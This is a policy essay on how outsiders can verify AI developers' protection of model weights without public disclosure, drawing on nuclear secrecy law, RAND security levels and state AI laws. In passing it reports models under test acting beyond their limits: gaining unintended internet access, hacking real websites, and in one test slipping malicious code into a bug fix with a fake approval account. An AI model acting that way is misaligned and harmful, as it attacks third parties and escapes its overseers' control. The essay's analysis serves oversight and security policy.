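# Verifying How Well AI Developers Protect Their Models Without Publishing the Details: What Nuclear Secrecy Teaches

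## The problem of checking security that cannot be described in public

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Criminals and foreign states have reason to want the weights, so it is reasonable for governments and the public to ask how well the developer guards them, but a full public answer would help thieves. Civilian nuclear power has had the same problem for decades. People near a reactor want to know that its guards could repel an attack, but publishing the guard plan would make an attack easier. Nuclear regulators let a small group of vetted people examine the details and give everyone else a summary. It is still unclear how much of that arrangement would work for AI, and the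 question has been pressing since December 2026.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale for protecting model weights, developed by RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A developer at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on keeping out skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both firms' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level three. Reuters said it could not verify the story independently.

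Anthropic disputed the way the paper characterised the assessments. RAND, the company said, had made them without access to its internal systems.

That is a fair complaint about method, but Anthropic had already conceded much of the substance in its August *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. A security blogger's post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the appendix on weights. Anthropic built its protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that can chain together "zero-days", software flaws nobody else knows about. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers.

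The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. RAND's third level roughly corresponds to criminal gangs, and Anthropic promises to stop those gangs but says its promise does not cover the more capable states. The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic is at that level or just below it, and so whether it achieves the protection it claims. The admission about states is easy to believe, because a company has little to gain from understating its defences. The claim to stop criminal gangs does need checking, and nobody can check it from the published text.

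Anthropic published a list of ten security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, a rule that machines run only approved programs, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. It attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, and, as noted on ai.rud.is, readers cannot even tell which six controls have caveats. Requiring two people to approve access is a strong defence, but a much weaker one if, say, an automated maintenance account can skip the rule. Readers know that exceptions exist but cannot judge how much they matter.

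Some arithmetic on the data limit shows why the blacking-out is still defensible. An imaginary model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file. Copying that file out of the network would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second. At one megabyte a second it would take more than eleven days, giving the defenders more time to notice. Publishing the rate that triggers the developer's alarm would help an outside expert judge the control, but it would also let a patient thief copy the file at just under that rate without setting off the alarm.

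### Why neither side's word settles it

An assessor without access can underrate or overrate a developer's security. RAND might have missed a defence that Anthropic never mentions in public, or credited one that exists on paper but that staff have learned to work around. Anthropic's remark about the rest of the industry has the same weakness, since Anthropic presumably has not inspected its rivals' networks.

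The developer's own assurances are unreliable for different reasons, most obviously money. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach, and these measures could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A company racing its competitors therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that its present defences are good enough.

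Honest error may be the bigger problem. Anthropic uses software filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, those filters did not run on the traffic of outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treats this failure as the most serious matter in the August report. Around 50,000 people had unfiltered access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so the company had no log in which to notice the problem. If a regulator had asked an executive during those eleven months whether the filters were on, the executive could have said yes in good faith.

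Something similar happened with Anthropic's tests of its own models. The commentator thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models under test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review after events at OpenAI. Neither failure exposed any weights, but both suggest that a developer can be wrong about whether its own controls are working, which makes even an honest internal report weak evidence.

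### What a thief would get

Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing, scarce specialists and billions of dollars, and nearly all of that spending goes into producing the weights. Georgakopoulos (2026) pointed out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that a thief gets much of the value without the cost. If that were the only problem, weight theft would be industrial espionage, and only the developer's shareholders would need to worry about it.

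The public has a stake in how well developers protect a model's weights, because many safeguards run as separate software that a thief can leave out. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 for general use but limited Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. ai.rud.is reports that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 differs in having broader filters around it. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it without oversight from the developer. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) distinguishes this danger from the more familiar worry about leaked user data.

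Tests have partly shown what a frontier model does in that condition. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, with the normal safeguards off for Mythos 5. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. In the worst case, the model tried to slip a malicious program into open-source software by hiding it in a genuine bug fix and using a second account to fake approval of the change. Nobody had told the model to attack those targets, but a thief could give a stolen model that instruction.

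A stolen copy of a model's weights also cannot be recalled. In another Anthropic incident, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key, which let them use a restricted model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of it, because the model was still running on computers it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model. Anthropic might not even have noticed the theft, since the original file would still have been in place.

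Criminals and corporate rivals would try to steal model weights, but most of the concern in Washington is about China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own on the answers. The finding therefore shows strong demand for what American models can do, but not that anyone has stolen their weights. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

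The companies' networks now also hold other things that a foreign intelligence service would want. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems, and Faisal observes that an adversary could steal those discoveries.

### Verification and disclosure

Much of the argument about AI security confuses verification with disclosure. Verification means establishing that a claim about a developer's security is true, using evidence the developer does not control. Disclosure means making security information public, as distinct from giving it to an approved reviewer. A developer can disclose a great deal that nobody has verified, as with the list of ten controls. It is also possible for a reviewer to verify a claim and disclose almost nothing beyond the result.

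Transparency is a looser term that usually means a developer's general habit of disclosure. Anthropic does rather well by that measure. thezvi was at first sceptical of its risk reports but came round to them because the company revealed alarming things that it did not have to. But a transparent company can still be mistaken, as the eleven months without filters show. People rely on trust where they cannot check. Verification moves that trust from the developer to the checker, which is an improvement only if the checker is competent, had real access and loses nothing by reporting bad news.

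AI already has a small example of an outsider reading secret material, keeping it secret and still publishing an unwelcome finding. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models carried very low risk from automating research. Anthropic gave it material that the public has not seen. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had shown METR all the text that it withheld from the public and asked whether withholding it was appropriate.

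As it stands, this review is not a model for checking weight security. It covered research automation and did not test anybody's defences. Anthropic also supplied the material, so METR's evidence was not fully outside the developer's control. Anthropic largely sets the terms of such reviews too, because it writes and amends the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the rules on choosing outside reviewers and on their access. According to thezvi, the trust that forms part of Anthropic's governance could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

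The leaked RAND ratings were nearly the opposite case. The public got a verdict without a named source or an account of the evidence, and the company could dismiss it by citing the lack of access.

### Who needs to know what

A regulator needs the most information. It has to decide whether a developer may continue as it is or must fix something by a certain date, so it needs the six blacked-out caveats, the test results and the power to ask for more. Voluntary commitments do not supply this. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies that include information security measures, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but the companies drafted these policies themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement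 is useful only to the extent that someone can check whether a company has met it.

Legislators must judge whether the law is adequate and whether the regulator is doing its work, so they need the pattern of failures and repairs more than the settings of any one firewall. They can also receive secrets, as with the House committee's November report, which has a public text and a classified annex. But where no regulator has looked first, legislators depend on what the company tells them. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), for example, wrote to Anthropic about the hacking incidents during its tests. The congressman's staff worked from Anthropic's own reply, from which they could establish that the earliest incident dated from April 2026, that it went unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. They could question the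 weak points in that account but had no evidence of their own to check it against.

The public needs the least detail, but more than a bare assurance. A useful statement would give the kind of attacker the developer can withstand, who checked this and when, how much the checker could see, and whether the developer had fixed earlier faults on time. None of this would show a thief where the weaknesses are. Customers, investors and people who might be harmed by a stolen model could all use this information, but the reports of December 2026 gave them only the first item, second-hand.

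### The nuclear arrangement in outline

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities. A power reactor's licence obliges its operator to defend the plant against a specified threat, known as the design basis threat. The NRC publishes a general description of this threat but keeps details, such as the number of attackers and their weapons, secret. The operator then writes a security plan to defeat it. Federal rules protect the plan as Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified security details that the public may not see. Only people who have passed a background check and need the plan for their work may read it.

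Cleared inspectors check the plant against its security plan. At least once every three years they also oversee a force-on-force exercise, in which a mock assault team attacks the plant and the guards try to stop it. The operator must correct any weakness the exercise exposes, and the NRC can threaten to take away the licence of an operator that does not. Each year the NRC reports to Congress in two versions, one with the protected findings and one for the public. The public version gives the number of exercises and how many went badly, but not how the attackers got in.

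## Which security facts are kept secret, and by whose decision

Reactor operators and frontier AI developers both normally keep their security plans secret, and the secrecy looks the same from outside. But the state imposes it on reactor operators, who would be committing a crime if they deliberately published their guard plans. Developers mostly choose it, and one that published its security plan would at worst upset some customers and breach a few contracts.

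### Four kinds of secrecy

Classified information, the most strictly protected kind, takes two main forms at nuclear facilities, according to NRC's *Information Security*. Officials classify National Security Information under an executive order because its release would damage national security. Restricted Data is information that would help someone design, make or use a nuclear weapon. It is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, and stays secret until the government determines, under the U.S. Code, that publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

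Safeguards Information is unclassified, but the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2005) that holders must treat it more like classified information than like ordinary business secrets. Congress created the category in 1980, in section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the test in the U.S. Code, the NRC must prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a plant's detailed security measures if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national defence "by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The word "significantly" narrows the test, because almost any fact about a plant would be of some use to a thief or saboteur.

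The NRC turned that test into a list. The list in eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, the online text of the rule, includes alarm wiring, patrol schedules, passwords, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Someone still has to decide whether a particular document falls under the rule. That person may well work for the operator, but must put their name, job title and organisation, and the date, on the first page so that anyone who later doubts the decision knows whom to ask.

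Trade secrets are a much looser category. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), the first version of the state's AI safety law, defined them in a way close to the standard American definition. Almost any business or technical information qualifies if it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner decides what to treat as a trade secret, and a court normally examines the claim only if somebody sues.

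Contractual confidentiality is a promise by an employee, auditor or supplier not to reveal certain information. It covers whatever the parties wrote into the agreement, whether or not the information is valuable or dangerous.

| Kind of secrecy | Who may see the information | What holders must do | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | People with a high enough government clearance and a need to know | Follow government rules on storage and sharing | For Restricted Data, up to life in prison if the leaker intends to injure the United States |
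| Safeguards Information | People with a need to know who pass an FBI records check and a background check, with some exemptions by occupation | Lock it away, mark every page, keep it off computers connected to open networks | Civil penalties; up to two years in prison for a wilful breach, or twenty with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Trade secret | Anyone the owner chooses | Make reasonable efforts at secrecy, or lose the protection | A lawsuit or prosecution for a thief; nothing for an owner who discloses it |
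| Contractual confidentiality | Anyone the parties agree on | Whatever the contract requires | Damages, or the loss of a job or a customer |

The U.S. Code sets the prison terms for the two nuclear categories, and the accompanying fines are surprisingly small. A wilful breach of the Safeguards Information rules carries a fine of up to $5,000. Under another part of the Code, an operator's employee who knowingly passes on Restricted Data, but without intending or expecting harm to the country, faces at most a $12,500 fine. NRC's *Safeguards Information (SGI) Awareness Training* warns that even an inadvertent release can bring penalties. Under the eCFR, the duty to protect the information binds every person who "produces, receives, or acquires" it, including people who have never held a nuclear licence.

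### A duty for the operator, a choice for the developer

An operator cannot waive the secrecy of its guard plan, because the secrecy exists to protect the public. The NRC's discretion is also limited. Section 147 requires it to apply "the minimum restrictions needed", take public comment before making a rule, and justify the rule to Congress, describing the alternatives it considered. Courts can review its decisions, and the section gives it no authority to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees.

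Congress itself denied the NRC any power to keep the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments secret. The NRC does protect the schedules, but only until ten days after the last shipment in a series. A town can therefore find out that spent fuel passes through it, but not the dates in advance.

A frontier developer has no such limits on what it withholds, and few on what it reveals. Anthropic chose to publish its list of controls and to black out the exceptions, and it could reverse either decision at short notice. A developer can also sell a secret, for instance by licensing a security design to another company, or show investors a test result it keeps from everyone else. Publishing the data rate that sets off its alarm would be unwise, but it would break none of the secrecy rules described here. Leaving the choice to the developer can therefore lead to too much disclosure as well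 as too little.

The more common worry is that developers will use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. A developer that fails a test of its defences might call the result a trade secret, because a rival could use it to win customers and it therefore has some economic value while it stays unknown. A court might reject that argument, but only after hearing a case. The developer could also keep the result secret through a confidentiality agreement with the testers, without having to show economic value. By contrast, Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, and embarrassment alone would not pass the section 147 test either.

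The nuclear rules are less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. Some details of a plant's security are neither classified nor Safeguards Information, and the NRC must protect them in the same way as commercial information. The rules also keep the public from learning about an unrepaired defect that would be dangerous to reveal, even though it may also be very embarrassing, but in the nuclear case the regulator has seen the defect.

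### Redaction in California and New York

American states have begun to put some legal limits on what a developer may redact. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law.

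A developer that redacts information must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

This is better than unexplained redactions, but much less strict than section 147. The developer itself judges what is necessary, and it can redact trade secrets even if publishing them would not endanger the public. It could arguably meet the explanation requirement by saying only that six of ten controls have exceptions, withheld for cybersecurity reasons. The redaction clause does not require the developer to send the original to the state. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The five-year rule presumably exists so that an investigator or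 a court can demand the original later, which would help prove that a company had lied, but somebody would first need a reason to investigate.

SB 53 also lets developers keep some thefts secret. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but unauthorised access to model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and only studied them, the developer could decide for itself whether to tell the state.

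The redaction clause in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies California's nearly word for word, with the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year period, though New York's rules started out quite different. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and in March 2026 signed the amendment that replaced its contents, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

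The original text of New York's bill would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a developer's safety and security protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The developer would have had to keep the full version while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. It would also have had to report a theft of model weights, even one that caused no injury, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These provisions would have brought New York fairly close to the nuclear arrangement, in which officials can read information withheld from the public.

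New York's law still differs from California's. New York developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state office that enforces the law may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, although the legislature did not specify that the copies would be unredacted. New York does less to limit contractual secrecy. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and its attorney general may pass their reports to the legislature or the federal government.

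### The case for secrecy

The usual argument for keeping security details from the public holds only if the details would help an attacker, secrecy keeps them from the attackers who matter, and the security gained is worth more than the public scrutiny lost.

Publishing security details helps attackers in some cases. An attacker who knows how many guards a plant has, for example, knows how many people to bring. The best objection to secrecy comes from the Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a defence that fails once somebody reads a description of it was never much good. Requiring two people to approve access to weights works about as well when the thief knows about the rule. Passwords, patrol times and unrepaired flaws, however, function like keys,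 and disclosing them does nothing to improve the design. The claim that disclosure helps attackers is therefore true of a fairly narrow set of facts, much narrower than "anything about our security".

It is harder to show that withholding the details keeps them from the spies Washington fears most. An intelligence service that can steal a model's weights can presumably also steal the documents that describe how the weights are protected, or recruit one of the many people who need to read them. Redaction would then keep the details only from critics, customers and amateur hackers.

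Secrecy can still make a spy's work slower and less certain. A stolen plan may be out of date, and the theft itself might alert the defenders. To preserve that uncertainty, the NRC instructs staff to answer "no comment" when asked whether leaked protected information is accurate. It also requires holders to store the documents in locked containers and work on them only on isolated computers. A developer that blacked out its security plan in a public report but kept the full version on its ordinary office network would be neglecting the more important protection. Simply withholding the documents probably works much better against criminal gangs, which have fewer ways to get them.

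Keeping security facts secret also means losing useful outside scrutiny. Congress wrote in the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Policy of Commission*) that the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" is essential to scientific and industrial progress. Congress was thinking more of scientific and technical information than of guard plans, but the point applies to security too, because outsiders can notice mistakes that insiders have stopped seeing.

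Publication is not always the remedy. A published description of Anthropic's bioweapon filters would probably not have revealed that they were off for its contractors, because finding that out required looking at the running system. An independent reviewer with access could have done so without any public disclosure. In nuclear power, the NRC's inspectors supply much of the scrutiny that secrecy takes away, but neither California's nor New York's redaction rule provides for such a reviewer. For AI, then, the claim that losing this scrutiny does little harm is the weakest of the three. The good case for keeping some details from the public does not justify keeping them from everyone outside the company.

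### Four hard examples

The NRC's rules offer a rough way to sort the facts a developer might want to hide, although none of them applies to AI.

A developer can encrypt its model weights and keep the decryption keys in separate hardware. The layout of this key-storage system should stay secret, because a diagram showing which machines hold the keys, and how they connect to everything else, would give a thief a list of targets. The nearest nuclear equivalents are alarm layouts and lock designs, which the NRC protects. The developer could safely reveal that it keeps the keys in dedicated hardware and that no single employee can release them.

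**The number of staff who can copy the weights.** This number is less useful to an attacker than the size of a nuclear plant's response force, which the NRC protects. An attacker can plan an assault around the number of guards, but someone hoping to bribe an employee needs a name, which a headcount does not supply. The public would also learn a lot from the number, because a developer where 20 people can copy the weights has a very different insider problem from one where 2,000 can. If the number were three, outsiders might identify those people from job titles, but publishing a range, such as "fewer than 50", would mostly avoid that problem. A developer with an embarrassingly high number would have an obvious motive to call it sensitive, so this is probably the example where the public should be most suspicious of a redaction.

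Under the eCFR, officials decide case by case whether to disclose a defect that was found in a failed test and has since been repaired. They weigh what disclosure might reveal about trends and how it would affect other plants with similar security systems. Reports containing only general information may be released once the operator has finished the repairs. The concern about similar systems is serious for AI because developers often rely on the same cloud companies and open-source software, so a flaw that one has fixed may still be open at another. It would be sensible to warn the other developers before publishing. Someone other than the developer that made the repair should also confirm that it worked.

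When a security test exposes a weakness that has not yet been repaired, the public should not get the details. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects uncorrected weaknesses as Safeguards Information and may go further and classify an "uncompensated" vulnerability, meaning one with no temporary measure to cover it. But the operator cannot hide the weakness from the NRC. An AI developer in California could redact the same kind of failure on cybersecurity grounds, and the redaction clause would not oblige it to tell the state. This creates a bad incentive, because the flaw qualifies for secrecy for as long as the company leaves it unrepaired. Secrecy about unrepaired flaws therefore needs a repair deadline, and someone outside the company needs to know when that deadline has passed.

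### Extending atomic secrecy law to AI

Some proposals go well beyond security plans and would classify AI research itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the government might do this, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They worry that a published discovery could help a hostile group build a dangerous model without stealing any weights. They do not argue that classification should be a priority, and much of the paper is about how it might fail in court.

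The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects academic research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. An order forbidding publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think that a classification scheme may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI meets that standard. The government would have difficulty showing this for a single paper on training methods, because the paper's effects might take years to appear and would depend on what many other people did with it.

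The government once briefly won such an order over nuclear weapons. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that the government argued the danger lay in bringing together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and that the judge blocked publication with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material. If the hydrogen bomb justified only a temporary and reluctant order, a clever way of training a language model is unlikely to justify a stronger one.

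Courts have also considered whether software is protected speech. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing it. A district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and its decision is not binding precedent today. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which instruct a computer and mean nothing to a human reader. A law against releasing weights would therefore be easier to defend than a law against explaining how to make them.

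Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. A model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources. If people could freely download the weights and extract the answer, the weights themselves might be secret from the start. But Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if anyone with a capable model can do the same, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps in building a bomb than on restricting the information.

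That doubt matters much less for a developer's security plan, because a student who can rediscover a principle of physics still cannot deduce where Anthropic keeps its encryption keys. Section 147 is therefore a better model than the law on Restricted Data, since it covers only specific facts about particular facilities whose disclosure would significantly raise the risk of an attack. An AI version would mostly restrain companies from publishing things they already prefer to keep private. But if, like the original, it bound everyone who acquired the information, a reporter with a leaked security plan would have a legal duty to protect it, and the objection to prior restraints would return in full.

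Regulators cannot extend the existing law to AI developers. Section 147 applies only to nuclear materials and facilities, and under the preceding section of the U.S. Code, the NRC can restrict information only where a statute authorizes it. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI and decide whether it binds reporters as well as companies.

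## What counts as adequate protection

A regulator who could read a developer's entire security plan would still need a standard for judging whether it is adequate. That standard has to specify the attacker, because a fence that keeps out burglars will not keep out an army. The NRC's design basis threat specifies the attacker for reactors. No regulator has done the same for frontier developers, though one could adopt the scale of attackers that RAND has published.

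### The attacker a reactor must be able to defeat

eCFR's *Purpose and scope* gives a surprisingly vivid public description of the design basis threat. The attackers are well trained, possibly by the military, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know which equipment to destroy. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, travel by land or water, and may enter as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several. Someone on the staff may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the violence. The operator must also prepare for an insider, a vehicle bomb on land or water, and a cyber attack.

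The numbers are Safeguards Information, so a resident near a plant can learn that the guards prepare for a truck bomb but not how large a bomb they prepare for. The entry on digital attacks is the least informative because it is only the words "a cyber attack", although the NRC covers computer security at more length in a separate rule.

An operator who thinks the threat is too severe cannot substitute a milder one. NRC has had such a standard in its regulations since 1979, reviews it regularly, and expects operators to defend against the threat it describes "with high assurance". After the attacks of September 2001, NRC issued a tougher version as orders to operators on 29 April 2003. Congress then told it to revise the regulations too, and *Design Basis Threat*, NRC's final rule of 2007, applied similar requirements generally. The revised text added boat bombs, cyber attacks and simultaneous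 attacks by several teams.

This arrangement is attractive for AI because the regulator decides what kind of attacker developers must defend against. The drawback is that the public has to trust the secret numbers. If operators persuaded the NRC to expect fewer attackers, the published text could stay the same.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the nearest equivalent for model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists, including security staff from frontier companies and from government. It sorts attackers into five groups by their resources, defines a security level for each group and, unlike the NRC, publishes the numbers.

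| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can bring to one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at random | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access |
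| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, and a state's help |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND then listed 38 routes to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Others include bribery, picking up a machine's stray electronic emissions, armed break-in and military takeover. Experts scored each group of attackers from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to succeed by each route, and RAND placed the defence against each route in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using it. Eight routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker groups but open to states, so a company aiming only for SL3 can leave them undefended. A company cannot make up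 for neglecting one route by spending more on another. If an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, attackers can steal that copy however well the company protects the main one.

SL1 is mostly what a company gets from modern commercial software and a reputable cloud provider, plus passwords, access logs and basic training. At SL2 the company follows good industry practice everywhere, keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices, and brings in outside reviewers.

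At SL3 the developer must assume that an attacker already has some access. It moves the weights to dedicated machines and lets staff use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team, with access to the design and the code, tries to break in. The developer also needs two independent layers of security, so that one mistake is not enough to lose the weights.

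At SL4, the developer largely stops relying on software for protection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing protects the weights even while a chip is using them. The developer also bans unauthorised devices, vets its investors, employs people who can discover unknown software flaws, and has four independent layers of security. These measures considerably reduce convenience and speed.

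SL5 requires eight layers and protection equivalent to the government's rules for top-secret intelligence. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Reaching a level would not guarantee a company's security. RAND says only that a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers concerned, which is well short of the NRC's high assurance. The experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND described its lists as "neither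 a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 used the scale for a stricter purpose than RAND intended.

### Standards written since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, is trying to turn the top level into a usable specification. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

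The draft puts the weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted disks, and each enclave must fit in one building. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it impractical to train a single model across several data centres. They also point out that the security features of current commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks.

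The draft is weaker on verification. The company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the buildings. In government practice, an outside authority would accredit them. Someone independent would still need to check an SL5 claim made under these rules.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the choice to the company, but requires the company to state it. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer that signs the Code must set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The developer can therefore decide whether a foreign intelligence service is "expected", whereas a reactor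 operator does not write its own design basis threat.

A stated goal is still useful because an inspector can test a company against it. The Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, but the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could at least ask a developer why its goal leaves out China.

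American work has concentrated on securing data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats. In July NIST, the government's standards agency, followed with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), explains that the draft responds to the federal AI Action Plan's call for high-security standards. The draft analyses threats and gaps, but it offers only basic recommendations and does not specify an attacker that developers must be able to defeat.

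### The enemy-state exemption

Copying the nuclear arrangement is seriously difficult here because a company applying to build or run a reactor does not have to provide measures specifically against attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* sets out this rule, which is section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted it in 1967, while a Florida man was opposing two planned reactors near Miami because Cuba might attack them. A federal appeals court upheld the exemption the following year. The NRC has since repeated it for standardised reactor designs in *Attacks and destructive acts*.

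The boundary is blurry, because a terrorist group could also be an "other person" who is an enemy of the country. Operators must still prepare for trained attackers who expect to die. In practice, operators are responsible for defending against threats up to the design basis threat, and the government is responsible for anything worse. For example, the public text mentions land and water vehicles but not aircraft, and the NRC left active defence against air attack to other federal agencies, including the military.

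This bargain makes sense for reactors. A foreign army that attacks an American power station has started a war, and the United States has armed forces to deter or respond to such an attack. A company's guards could add very little. The attack would also be obvious, so the government would know it had to do its part.

None of this holds for stealing weights, which is quiet and deniable. It is also routine for the people who would do it. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year. And the government cannot station troops to stop the theft, because the attack happens inside the company's own computers. If Congress copied section 50.13 into an AI law, it would excuse developers from defending against the threat that most worries the federal government, and no one else would be in a position to do so.

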